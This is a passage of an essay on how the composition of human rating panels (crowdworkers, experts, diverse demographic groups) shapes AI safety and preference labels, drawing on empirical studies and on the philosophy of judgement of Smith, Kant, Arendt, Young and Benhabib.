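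The study is therefore good evidence that lay panels can approach professional accuracy on factual questions, but we can't tell from it whether the panels' political diversity contributed. In *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) review research that also supports this favourable view of crowds. Three of the review's four authors worked on the 2021 study, so it isn't an independent check.

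### Juries and unknown guilt

A criminal trial also depends on facts, but researchers seldom know whether the defendant committed the crime. They can more easily check how well a jury handled the evidence, or how often juries convict, than whether a verdict was correct.

In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006), the psychologist Samuel Sommers had six-person mock juries discuss the trial of a Black defendant charged with sexual assault. Some juries were all White, while others had four White and two Black members. The mixed juries discussed a wider range of information. White jurors contributed to this difference too, because they cited more facts on mixed juries than on all-White ones. They also made fewer errors. Even before discussion began, White jurors on mixed juries were more lenient towards the defendant.

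Sommers could check the jurors' statements against the trial they had watched, so this is evidence of more accurate discussion but not of more accurate verdicts. The evidence also applies only loosely to AI safety ratings, since most raters work alone and never learn who else is on the panel.

*The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012) examines real verdicts in two Florida counties. The pool of potential jurors there varied from day to day, and on some days it included no Black members. This variation was largely due to chance, so juries drawn from pools with and without Black members should have heard similar cases.

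| Pool of potential jurors | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

Juries convicted Black defendants less often and White defendants more often when the pool included a Black member, so the mixed pools did not simply produce more lenient juries.

The study implies that some juries were wrong, though it can't show which kind of pool produced more accurate verdicts. If juries from the two kinds of pool heard the same mix of cases, at least 10% of Black defendants would have received a different verdict from a jury drawn from the other kind. Assuming each case has one correct verdict, one of the two juries must be wrong each time. Equal conviction rates for Black and White defendants don't prove that juries from the mixed pools reached the right verdicts, because the evidence might be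 stronger against one group than the other.

### Image ratings checked against a policy

When the standard is a written policy, a developer can compare a panel's verdicts with those of raters trained to apply it. *Whose View of Safety?* provides data for this comparison in DIVE, a set of 1,000 images paired with the prompts that produced them. The pairs came from a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that lead image generators to produce something unsafe. One prompt was "beautiful secretary", and another described an elephant asleep in red paint. The contest organisers had already asked five policy-trained raters to judge each image.

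For DIVE, researchers recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom to fill 30 combinations of two genders, three age groups and five ethnic groups. After removing unreliable raters, they had 637, or about 21 per combination. Each person rated roughly 50 images from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Each image received about 32 ratings, or around one from each combination.

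Raters in some of these combinations agreed with one another more than with outsiders. On GRASP's index, where 1 means no difference, Black Generation Z raters scored 1.39 and Black Millennials 1.30. Both results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Black raters as a whole scored only 1.12, so combining the age groups would have hidden some of the pattern.

*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same project, compared each group with the policy-trained raters. The researchers took a group's most common score for an image and counted the image as flagged if that score reached a chosen cutoff. They then calculated what share of the group's flags the policy raters also flagged (precision) and what share of the policy raters' flags the group also flagged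 (recall).

| Type of harm | Group | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Black raters | Highest of the ethnic groups at almost every cutoff | Highest at cutoffs of 2 and above |
| Sexual content | Latine raters | Lowest of the ethnic groups at almost every cutoff | Lowest |
| Violence | Black raters | Lowest of the ethnic groups at cutoffs of 3 and 4 | Highest at cutoffs of 3 and 4 |
| Violence | Generation Z raters | Lowest of the age groups | Lowest |
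| Violence | Women | Lower than men's | Higher than men's at cutoffs of 2 and above |

A group with a lower threshold for harm will flag more of the images that the policy raters flagged, but also more of the images they didn't. Women and Black raters showed this pattern on violence. On bias, Black raters flagged more of the images that the policy raters flagged and fewer of those they didn't, which a lower threshold alone wouldn't normally produce. Latine raters on sexual content and Generation Z raters on violence did the opposite, so they probably disagreed with the policy raters about which images were worst as well as how strict to be.

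Black raters were the most accurate ethnic group on bias by the policy standard. This is useful evidence for Parrish and colleagues' proposal to assign raters to topics, but it has two weaknesses. Each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image, so replacing one rater could easily change the group's most common score. Rastogi and colleagues also had no demographic information about the policy raters, so they couldn't separate the effect of policy training from that of background. They caution that the data aren't sufficient to decide who is best suited to rate which content.

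Both papers also accept that the policy raters may be mistaken. Most policy raters judged about a quarter of the images safe when the diverse panel judged them unsafe, and the gap was largest for bias. Two automated safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, agreed with the policy raters that 68% of the bias images were safe, compared with 38% of the sexual images and 35% of the violent ones. *Whose View of Safety?* concludes that existing evaluations may have "blind spots" that a diverse panel covers better.

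This conclusion is weakened because the researchers gave priority to images on which the policy raters were divided, or on which most of them had disagreed with the contestant who submitted the image as unsafe. Most policy raters called 53% of images unsafe in the original contest data, compared with 24% in DIVE. Images selected partly because policy raters had passed them will include some passed by mistake, so a second group of policy raters would probably have flagged more of them too. In a fair test, new policy raters would have judged the same images as the varied panel.

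Two other choices could have made the varied panel look more sensitive. Its members scored harm to themselves and harm to others separately, and the researchers used the higher score, whereas the policy raters gave a single answer. During screening, the researchers manually reviewed anyone who chose "not harmful" for more than 35 images. That check would catch careless raters, but it could also have led them to remove some raters who were sincere but lenient.

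*Whose View of Safety?* also simulated the effect of changing a small panel. For each image, the researchers drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and turned each set's average into a verdict. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images that one panel flagged and the other passed in at least half of the runs. Of the 450 bias images, panels of Black, Latine or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else passed. Panels of White raters passed 17 bias images that other raters flagged. For each type of harm, panels of women flagged 9 to 14 images that panels of men passed.

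Changing the panel's ethnicity therefore shifted about 5 or 6% of the verdicts on bias. Some of that shift may be chance. Each ethnic group gave only about six ratings per image, so every draw of five included nearly the same people, and one unusually strict rater could affect all 100 runs. It is harder to explain by chance why White panels differed in the opposite direction from the other three.

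DIVE provides evidence that verdicts shift when the panel changes, but not that a mixed panel is more accurate than a uniform one of the same size. The mixed panel's extra flags are errors if the policy is the standard. They may be correct if the policy misses real bias, but confirming that would require a different standard.

### Experts in place of crowdworkers

Some questions, such as which of two acceptable replies is better, have neither a known answer nor a policy to decide them. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined two datasets in which people compared pairs of chatbot replies and either chose a winner or called a tie. The raters judged overall quality rather than harm, but developers use such comparisons to train reward models and rank chatbots.

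In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of replies. In MT-Bench, Jha compared the benchmark's creators with experts they had recruited, so that dataset doesn't compare crowdworkers with experts. To avoid breaking ties within a panel, Jha limited the main analysis to items on which each panel was unanimous.

| Dataset | Panels | Items | Different label | Opposite winner |
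|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Crowdworkers and experts | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| MT-Bench | Benchmark authors and experts | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% |

These rates look high for unanimous panels, but Jha gives no baseline for two panels of the same kind. The experts in MultiPref disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all items, so a second pair of experts would often have contradicted the first.

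A rough calculation shows how often two unanimous pairs would disagree by chance. Suppose crowdworkers and experts have the same opinions, and on every item two-thirds of them choose the most popular of the three answers and one-sixth choose each of the others. Two people will then disagree half the time, as the experts did, and two unanimous pairs will give different labels in 20% of cases. Most of the 23.6% disagreement in MultiPref could therefore have arisen without any difference between experts and crowdworkers. The 20% figure would be lower if some items were much clearer than others, because unanimous pairs would then come mostly from the clear items.

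Jha's tests of AI judges offer some evidence of a real difference between crowdworkers and experts. Three language models agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. This could mean that crowdworkers and language models tend to judge in similar ways, or that the experts' labels were noisier and so harder for anyone to match. Either way, a developer who reports how often an AI judge "agrees with humans" should specify which group of humans was used.

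A developer's tie-breaking rule can matter as much as its choice of raters. When Jha included all 10,461 items in MultiPref and applied different tie-breaking rules to the same ratings, the share of items on which crowdworkers and experts picked opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%.

Despite these changes to individual labels, replacing one panel with the other left the ranking of chatbots unchanged in both datasets. In MultiPref, a chatbot's win rate averages thousands of comparisons, so the comparisons it gains when the panel changes can offset those it loses. Changing the panel typically moved a chatbot's win rate by about 1.9 percentage points, while the top two chatbots were 11.1 points apart.

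Each ranking contained only six chatbots, however. Two neighbours in the MultiPref ranking were 0.8 points apart, and Jha estimates that they had a 38% chance of changing places. When Jha resampled the items, at least one chatbot moved in 28% of the resulting rankings. With ten chatbots spread over the same range of win rates, the chance that at least one would move rises to 86%, and with 20 a move is almost certain.

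A developer who only wants to know which of a few very different chatbots people prefer can therefore worry less about who rates them. The panel matters more to a developer training a reward model or a safety classifier, because that training uses the individual labels, which depend more on who gives them. The labels shifted in the study, but its data can't show how much of the shift came from expertise. The data also can't show that the experts were more accurate, because there was nothing outside the panels to check the labels against.

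### The same conversations four months later

Repeating a study with similar raters would provide the missing baseline. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) came close to this. In the first round, 96 raters in India and the United States answered 24 safety questions about the last chatbot reply in each of 990 conversations, with 40 people answering each question. Four months later, the researchers repeated the task with 96 raters, 19 of whom had taken part in the first round. The two rounds included 173 different people, the same number as in DICES-990, which seems to combine both rounds.

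In about a quarter of the conversations, each side had between 15 and 25 of the 40 raters. If those splits reflect the wider pool of raters, a random panel of three would return the less popular verdict on such a conversation between 32% and 50% of the time. A developer who replaced a panel of three and saw these verdicts change would have no reason to attribute the changes to the new members' backgrounds.

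Raters also contradicted themselves. Of the 19 who took part in both rounds, 11 changed at least ten answers about the same conversations. The other eight changed fewer than ten, but they may have been very consistent or may have seen few of the same conversations twice. One rater changed 3,199 answers. A rater could have answered at most 24,750 questions in both rounds, counting the question about whether each conversation made sense, so that rater changed at least 12.9% of their repeated answers.

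Some of the disagreement between raters must therefore be noise, meaning that the same person would answer differently on another day. Raters may sincerely reconsider a borderline reply, so a changed answer isn't always careless. But differences in gender, ethnicity or country can't explain these changes, because the same person gave both answers.

The researchers also found that some groups agreed among themselves more than others in the second round. On average, two American raters judging the same conversation disagreed on about one of the 24 questions, whereas two Indian raters disagreed on more than two. Women agreed with one another more than men did. Unusual individuals can skew these averages. Among Indian men, the average was about two questions for those recruited through one platform and more than four for those recruited through the other, which supplied only 12 Indian raters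 in total. The averages also don't correct for chance agreement, as alpha does.

The paper shows that individual ratings are unstable, but it doesn't report whether the group differences appeared in both rounds, or how many majority verdicts changed from one round to the next. Its design could answer both questions. For example, if 10% of verdicts changed between two rounds with similar raters, and 25% changed when Indian raters replaced American ones, the extra 15 percentage points would be evidence of a difference between the two countries' raters.

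### Whether experts settle the matter

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* tested whether using raters with professional training avoids these problems. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising together. They then worked separately to rate 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about topics such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, addiction and ADHD. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the chatbot stated its limits.

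The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the replies rather than between the raters. The correlation ranged from 0.09 for stating limits to 0.30 for active listening, and the researchers treated anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed slightly more about replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than about replies that risked punishing ADHD behaviour, a statistically significant difference of about 0.14 points on the five-point scale.

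As with alpha, a low correlation can exaggerate disagreement when most replies receive similar scores. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave average scores of 4.73 for severity of harm and 4.78 for its likelihood. A 5 on the rating scales means no foreseeable harm, so Rater C considered most replies nearly harmless. The paper's discussion reverses the scale and describes Rater C as seeing the most harm, but if the psychiatrists followed the printed scales, Rater C saw the least.

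The disagreement over stating limits is clearer. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 and explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help without claiming to be therapy. Rater A gave 170 replies a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. Each psychiatrist rated every reply only once, so the study couldn't measure how consistent each one was, but a pattern this regular can't be mostly noise.

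The paper attributes this pattern to incompatible clinical philosophies and argues that further discussion couldn't resolve it. The rating scale may be partly responsible. A score of 2 was for a reply that had no disclaimer and went too far into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role. A reply that recommended seeing a doctor but had no disclaimer fits neither description, so each psychiatrist had to decide whether the referral or the missing disclaimer mattered more. A company could settle this with a rule on whether chatbots must say they are AI. Röttger and colleagues' experiment with hate speech suggests that detailed instructions would make the ratings much more consistent, though the company would still have to defend its rule.

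Other disagreements would be harder to resolve with written guidelines. Rater A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, while Rater B worried that a safe but cold reply might lead a person to close the chat and never seek help. Rater B also pointed out that each psychiatrist had to imagine the user and might picture a different person. Professional training can't supply the missing information about the user, and it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions of harm. The paper cites a review in which clinicians' judgements of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance.

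Adding psychiatrists would make the average rating more stable. The intraclass correlation for all eight qualities together was 0.27. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average rating from 11 psychiatrists who varied as much as these three would have a reliability of about 0.8. Reaching the same reliability for stating limits would take about 42 psychiatrists. A panel that large could tell a developer what psychiatrists think of a reply on average, but the average might still combine two positions into one that few psychiatrists hold. The paper recommends that experts declare their clinical approach before rating, so that developers can see which scores depend on it.

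The study shows that replacing one qualified expert with another can change a verdict. If a developer required a score of at least 3 for stating limits, Rater C would reject at least 92% of the replies, while Rater A would accept nearly all of them. The study can't show whether a panel of psychiatrists is more accurate than a panel of laypeople, because it had no lay panel and no record of what happened to users.

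## Philosophers on judging from other people's standpoints

Developers can bring other points of view into a verdict by changing who sits on the panel. They can also ask each rater to consider how an item looks to other people before rating it. One of the psychiatrists who rated mental-health replies did this unprompted, by thinking of the person who might close the chat after a safe but cold answer.

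Philosophers have long disagreed about whether imagining another standpoint improves a judgement and about what a person should imagine. Adam Smith recommends picturing an observer with no stake in the matter. Immanuel Kant asks people to discount whatever is peculiar to their own situation, and Hannah Arendt asks them to picture themselves in many other situations in turn, though none of the three was writing about panels of raters.

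### Smith's impartial spectator

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, the Scottish philosopher and economist Adam Smith compares moral judgement with eyesight. From his desk, a landscape of woods and distant mountains seems no bigger than the small window he sees it through. He corrects the error by imagining himself at a spot about equally far from both, a habit so strong that he hardly notices it. People's own interests look too large to them for the same reason. Smith thinks a European who would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow would sleep soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China.

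Yet almost nobody would sacrifice all those lives to save the finger. Smith thinks kindness is too weak to overcome self-love, so he credits this refusal to a habit of looking at the choice as a third person with no connection to either side would. He calls this imagined judge the impartial spectator, or the "man within the breast".

Smith's spectator has to compare the two parties' views from a position that belongs to neither, because trading places with the other party only replaces one partial view with another. Suppose a rater who lost a brother to an overdose is judging a frank reply about drug doses. She may see only the danger from her own position, and only the answer's usefulness when she imagines herself as the user who asked.

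Smith doesn't think people are born with this ability. Someone who grew up alone could no more judge his own character than see his own face, and other people's reactions are the first mirror. As Ben-Moshe reconstructs the next step in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, people find out that the onlookers around them are often misinformed or have something to gain. Since people want to deserve approval as well as receive it, they begin to imagine an onlooker who knows the facts and has nothing at stake.

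Smith separates the spectator's judgement from public opinion by describing two courts. Actual people, the "man without", give the first verdict, and anyone can appeal from it to the spectator, the "man within". Smith gives the example of Jean Calas, whom a court in Toulouse wrongly convicted of murdering his son and had executed. Unanimity doesn't help if the judges are unsound. Smith points out that a man who has bribed every judge may win his lawsuit, but their agreement can't assure him that he was in the right.

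On this view, a panel's majority judgement is a verdict of the first court. It deserves respect to the extent that the raters understood the item and had no reason to favour one side.

Smith still gives real people a large role, partly because he thinks their agreement should matter to us in proportion to our own uncertainty. Mathematicians can ignore the public because they can prove their results, while poets worry about reviews because nobody can prove that a poem is good. This applies to borderline items, since a rater deciding whether a joke is cruel is closer to the poet than to the mathematician.

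A real spectator often has to wake the imagined one, whom Smith called "the man within", and strangers do this better than friends, who indulge us. When everyone around us is shouting the same thing, the man within gives his opinion "with fear and hesitation". Smith thought faction corrupted moral judgement more than anything except fanaticism, because partisans hear only from their own side while impartial onlookers are far away. A rater who has only discussed a subject with people who agree with her may therefore imagine a "neutral" observer who agrees with her too.

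That possibility is the main difficulty for Smith's account. If people build the spectator out of reactions they have encountered, it is unclear how the spectator could condemn a prejudice that everybody in their society shares. Ben-Moshe concedes that Smith's text does not settle whether each society has its own spectator or all of humanity shares one. Smith remarks, for example, that manners Russians would admire as polite might seem rude at the French court.

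Ben-Moshe proposes two stages. In the first stage, people correct errors of fact and restrain their self-interest, but they still apply their society's standards. A slaveholder at this stage might deal fairly with other slaveholders. In the second, people stop limiting whose interests they weigh, so slavery can no longer be justified because the interests of slaves count too.

The proposal gives a rater more guidance on whose interests to include than on how to learn what those interests are. Smith requires the spectator to be well informed, but a rater who has never met anyone from the group a comment attacks can count the group's members as equals and still misjudge how the comment affects them.

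Smith's view of moral rules is also relevant to the trouble policies have with borderline content. He thinks general moral rules summarise past reactions to particular cases. Someone who witnesses a murder, for example, doesn't need a rule to be horrified by it. Once established, rules help people whose anger or self-interest distorts their view of a case. People also appeal to rules in "complicated and dubious" cases as if they were the foundation of morality, but Smith thinks judgements of particular cases come first. If he is right, a rater who finds that the policy doesn't cover an item has to make the same kind of judgement that the policy's authors started from.

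### Kant on possible judgements

In *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant discusses judgements of beauty, for which there is no rule at all. Someone who enjoys the smell of a flower claims nothing about anyone else, and Kant accepts that the same smell may give another person a headache. But someone who calls the flower beautiful expects everybody to agree, yet can't prove it, because no list of features makes a thing beautiful. Kant wants to explain what could entitle a person to expect that agreement.

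Kant gives part of his answer in section 40. The person weighs their judgement "not so much" against the actual judgements of others as against the "merely possible" ones. To do this, they set aside whatever happens to limit their own view, such as the charm a thing has for them or their mood. This leaves a judgement that anyone could make in the same way. The person doesn't need to know what anybody else thinks. A rater could do this alone, by asking whether she dislikes a reply because of something in the reply or because it reminds her of a rude colleague.

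Kant then lists three maxims of ordinary good thinking:

1. think for oneself
2. think from the standpoint of everyone else
3. think consistently

He calls the second the maxim of enlarged thought. A mind is narrow, in his sense, when its private circumstances confine it, and a person of modest talent can still have an enlarged mind.

Kant's first maxim, to think for oneself, keeps the second, to think from the standpoint of everyone else, from turning into conformity. He describes a young poet who refuses to accept that his poem is bad, though his friends and the public say it is. Kant thinks the poet is mistaken about the poem but right not to give way merely because he is outnumbered. He should change his mind only when practice has sharpened his own judgement, as it later does. Nor can the praise of "a hundred voices" make someone find a building beautiful. Disagreement may give a person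 reason to suspect their own taste and look again, but it never proves them wrong.

Kant contrasts judgements of beauty with questions of fact. If one person sees a wood where everybody else sees a town, he has good reason to doubt his eyes, because what many people have observed can be adequate proof. Kant would therefore not object to using a majority as evidence about facts, as Condorcet did. But he denies that a claim about beauty can rest on a "collection of votes".

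Kant's argument is of limited use to a developer for two reasons. First, his claim that we are entitled to expect others to agree assumes that the mental powers involved in judging work the same way in everyone. This may be plausible for perceiving the form of a flower, but it is harder to accept for judging a coded insult. Second, setting aside one's personal circumstances could make the judgement worse if those circumstances are how one knows that the phrase is an insult.

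Kant also didn't think moral judgements work like this. He held that moral feeling, unlike taste, depends on definite concepts and a law of reason. Arendt, not Kant, claimed that people should judge public questions the way he thought they judged beauty.

### Arendt's representative thinking

Hannah Arendt, a German-born American political theorist, believed that Kant had found the basis of political judgement without realising it. In "Truth and Politics", an essay in *Between Past and Future*, she first separates opinions from truths. That Germany invaded Belgium in August 1914 remains true however many people deny it. Debate can't establish such facts, and people need them before they can form sound opinions. In the example of the chatbot and the flat-Earth believer, the shape of the Earth is a fact, but whether kindly changing the subject does any harm may be a matter of standpoint.

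Arendt is more suspicious than Kant of relying on majorities, even on questions of fact. When witnesses conflict, the only way to decide is often to go with the larger number. She considers this thoroughly unsatisfactory because most of the witnesses may be lying, and the comfort of belonging to a majority can encourage people to lie. In the terms of the jury theorem, she doubts that the witnesses are independent.

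Opinions need a different method, which Arendt calls representative thinking. Someone forms an opinion by considering an issue from the standpoints of people who are absent. She describes this as "being and thinking in my own identity where actually I am not." She distinguishes it from empathy, in which a person tries to be or feel like somebody else, and from "counting noses" and joining the majority.

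She illustrated the difference in lectures from the mid-1960s, later published as "Some Questions of Moral Philosophy". In her example, she looks at a slum dwelling and imagines how she would feel if she had to live there. She takes up the residents' position without adopting their opinion, which may differ from hers because time and hopelessness may have dulled them to their condition. A rater who thinks this way could call a reply harmful even if the people it demeans have stopped objecting to such replies.

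Arendt claims that an opinion becomes more valid the more standpoints a person considers and the better they imagine them. She reasons that nothing can prove an opinion the way evidence proves a fact, so an opinion's quality depends on its impartiality. To be impartial, a person has to work through conflicting views until they have seen the issue from every side.

The claim is easier to assess as a test of whether a judgement depends on the judge's own position. Suppose a joke about deafness seems harmless to a rater with good hearing. She then imagines being a deaf employee whose manager tells the joke, the parent of a deaf child, and a deaf comedian who might have written it. If the joke seems harmless only when she imagines herself unaffected by it, her first reaction depended on her position, but if it seems harmless from all these standpoints, she has better grounds for her verdict.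 Adding the standpoint of a hearing colleague would help very little, so the variety of the standpoints matters more than their number.

The test can expose a dependence, but it doesn't explain how to decide when standpoints conflict, as they would if the comedian welcomed the joke and the employee dreaded it. Arendt writes that thinking finally "ascends" from the particular views to "some impartial generality", but she doesn't describe how. Champlin (2016), in *Enlarged Thought in Arendt and Kant*, discusses a passage from her 1970 lectures on Kant where she explains that this generality differs from that of a concept such as "house", which covers many individual buildings. It stays tied to the particular conditions of each standpoint the person has gone through. A rater therefore shouldn't expect to arrive at a rule, such as "jokes about disability are harmful", that would settle the next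 item.

Arendt acknowledges that a person's opinion also depends on whose standpoints they consider. In "The Crisis in Culture", from the same collection as "Truth and Politics", she adds that a judgement's claim to validity extends only to the people whose standpoints were considered. A rater who has considered only how a reply would strike other Americans can't claim that it is acceptable in India. Enlarged thinking therefore has a sampling problem, which is harder to detect than a panel's because nobody records whose standpoints a rater imagined.

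### An actor or a spectator

Scholars disagree about who should do this thinking. Zhang (2022), in *An Internalized Spectator*, traces how Arendt's view developed. In "The Crisis in Culture", citizens judge as they debate what to do, and Arendt links judging with the practical wisdom of a statesman. In the Kant lectures, the judge is a spectator who has withdrawn from the action and is impartial because he has no part in it. Arendt makes this withdrawal a condition of all judgement.

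If only spectators can judge, it is unclear how judgement could guide anyone who has to act. Ronald Beiner, who edited Arendt's lectures, and some other scholars conclude that her later theory is about how onlookers find meaning in events, and less about telling right from wrong. David Marshall argues that her early notes already unite the perspectives of spectator and actor. Zhang answers that early notes can't show what Arendt thought in the 1970s.

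Zhang's own solution is that the spectator fills a gap in the earlier essays. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas had complained that Arendt's theory of political power offered no way to tell well-founded convictions from illusory ones. Zhang sees a similar problem in her account of judgement, since people can demand everybody's agreement without having any right to it. On this interpretation, which brings Arendt close to Smith, the demand is justified only if the judgement would also stand from the position of someone with nothing to gain, so even a person in the middle of events must consult a spectator.

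The dispute is unlikely to end, because Arendt died before writing "Judging", the planned last part of *The Life of the Mind*, which would have settled it. Only a title page with two epigraphs was found. *Lectures on Kant's Political Philosophy* (Arendt, 1982) consists of teaching notes and related texts.

The answer would affect who should sit on a panel. Most raters are spectators in Arendt's sense, since they judge conversations between strangers. But a member of the group that a comment attacks has a stake in the verdict, and under a strict spectator theory that would count against her. In "Truth and Politics", Arendt sets a more lenient condition, "liberation from one's own private interests", which people with such interests can meet by not letting them decide the matter. This is the more sensible requirement for panels, because excluding everyone with a stake would exclude those who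 know the most about some harms.

### Young's objection

In *Asymmetrical Reciprocity* (1997), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young argues that people with different histories and social positions can't adopt each other's perspectives. She says that when they try, they usually project their own fears and assumptions onto the other person and mistake the result for that person's point of view. Young was criticizing the philosopher Seyla Benhabib, who had made the ability to reverse perspectives central to moral respect.

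Her best-known example is a telephone survey that Oregon used to decide which treatments its public health programme should cover. Interviewers asked able-bodied people to imagine being blind or needing a wheelchair, and many said they would rather be dead. But people with these disabilities generally consider their lives well worth living. The respondents had imagined these lives as asked, and their answers could still have led the state to value disabled people's treatment less.

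Young thinks trying to imagine another person's standpoint can also do harm by making people stop listening. Someone who believes she has seen a matter through another person's eyes has little reason to ask that person about it. Young wants people to start by assuming they don't know how things look from the other position, and then ask. She keeps the term "enlarged thought", but she thinks people enlarge their thought through what others tell them about their situations.

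Arendt asks how she herself would feel and think in another person's place, without proposing to become that person. This makes the Oregon example a stronger objection to her method, because the respondents did the same thing. A sighted person who imagines going blind thinks of the loss but leaves out the years of learning to live without sight that have shaped a blind person's view. Arendt's slum example has the same weakness. She assumes that residents who don't share her outrage have become numb, when they may know something about the place that she doesn't.

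Ben-Moshe notes that Smith sometimes describes imagining oneself in another person's situation and elsewhere describes something more demanding, which is imagining being that person in that situation. The second would avoid the error in Oregon if anyone could do it well, but a rater would first have to learn a great deal about the other person, so Young's advice to ask still applies.

Hannah Arendt Center's *The Courage of Judgment* (2013) argues that readers who put too much weight on visiting other standpoints bring Arendt close to the empathy she rejected. People who are always in the imagined company of others may lose the conscience that comes from having to live with themselves. The essay suggests giving more weight to another figure in her lectures, the judge. On this account, a rater who had imagined a dozen reactions to a reply would still have to decide and take responsibility for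 the decision.

### Benhabib's defence

Benhabib agrees with Young more than their dispute suggests. In *Situating the Self* (1992), she criticises moral theories in which a single thinker works out what everyone could accept. Such a thinker considers only a "generalized other", a person with rights and interests but no particular history. A "concrete other" has a history, needs and a way of describing those needs, and only that person can say what these are. So she objects to Kant's reliance on possible judgements, since imagined people can't correct the person imagining them.

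She keeps enlarged thinking but wants it to happen in actual conversation. She thinks people should talk to those whom a decision affects and be willing to reason from each other's point of view, though they don't have to end in agreement. According to Zhang, she reads Arendt as a possible way to reconcile universal moral rules with attention to particular people and circumstances.

Young can be answered from Benhabib's position, since asking people is useless unless the listener has the imagination to use what they say. If a blind person explains that the hard part of her life is other people's pity, a sighted listener has to work out how ordinary offers of help might look to her. Without some ability to take up her reasons, the listener would know only what she said.

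Young can accept that listeners use their imagination and still deny that they reverse standpoints with the speaker. A listener can understand someone's account of an experience without being able to judge from inside it, and there will be some part of the experience they can't grasp. She thinks people who expect this are more likely to keep asking questions. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how confident a listener should be afterwards. The Oregon survey supports Young on that point, but it tested only people who had imagined a disability without talking to anyone who had it, so it doesn't show that people who have listened would make the same mistake.

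Both positions have practical limits. A chatbot's developer can't talk to everyone a reply might affect, some of whom will read it years later. The people it can reach will disagree, so a rater who asks one deaf person about the joke learns only that person's opinion. And some people get used to bad treatment, as Arendt suspected of the slum's residents, so their answers can't always be final.

Asking affected people is most valuable when their experience is furthest from the rater's own, for the same reason that standpoint epistemology supports recruiting them. Raters can more reliably imagine ordinary embarrassment, fear or annoyance, which almost everyone has felt. In either case, the developer could give raters accounts from affected people with the instructions, which would cost far less than arranging conversations. Experiments can test whether raters judge differently when prompted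 to think of others.

### Counting judgements and changing them

A vote collects people's existing judgements without changing them and, in its simplest form, weights them equally. In enlarged thinking, each person reconsiders their own judgement from other people's standpoints before anybody counts it.

Suppose ten raters judge a joke about a religious minority. The two who belong to the minority call it harmful and the other eight don't, so the majority verdict is "acceptable". To give the minority more influence, a developer could weight the two groups equally, which would raise the harm score from 20% to 50% without changing anyone's mind. Suppose instead that the raters first consider how the joke would strike a member of the minority, a friend who tells it and a stranger who overhears it. Perhaps five of the eight will then decide that it is harmful, while one of the two objectors decides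 that it is too mild to matter, bringing the harm score to 60%. The minority's reasons would then have changed the verdict, even though every vote still counts equally.

The panel still needs an aggregation rule, because careful people who have considered the same standpoints can disagree. Kant and Arendt explain how one person should reach a judgement, but not how to combine the judgements of ten people who have each done so and reached different answers.

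Whether to use the 20% or the 60% depends on what the verdict is meant to represent. A developer measuring public opinion needs the 20%, since most of the public will encounter the joke without first imagining the minority's situation. If the panel has authority to decide what a chatbot may say, the 60% is easier to defend, because people who make rules for others ought to consider them. The 60% may also be better evidence about harm, if the raters imagined the minority's situation correctly.

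Enlarged thinking can meet that condition less well than a vote does. Raters who all imagine the same group may draw on the same stereotype, so their mistakes are less likely to cancel out. By the earlier formula, nine raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to five independent ones, but if a shared stereotype raises the correlation to 0.5, they are equivalent to fewer than two. The exercise could then make the panel's average less reliable even if it made every rater less self-centred.

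## Asking raters to imagine others or discuss with them

In vicarious rating, a rater predicts how members of another group would judge an item. Researchers can test the prediction by comparing it with that group's own ratings of the item.

### Predicting what offends another party

Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, asked American Democrats, Republicans and independents how offensive a comment was to them, then how offensive members of the other two groups would find it. The comments were posted on YouTube news videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. One set of 1,110 comments covered any subject, and two sets of 600 contained the word "abortion" or "gun". Twenty people rated each comment, including at least six from each group.

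The researchers took the majority answer in each group and measured agreement with kappa. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) later reanalysed all the comments together in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, using Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between each group's most common answers. They count 2,338 comments rather than 2,310. The first column of figures below shows the baseline, how well the predictors' own reactions matched the other group's.

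| Who predicted whom | Own reactions, general comments | Predictions, general comments | Predictions, abortion comments | Predictions, all comments (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans predicting Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 | −0.05 | 0.33 |
| Independents predicting Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Democrats predicting Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Independents predicting Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
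| Democrats predicting independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.27 |
| Republicans predicting independents | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

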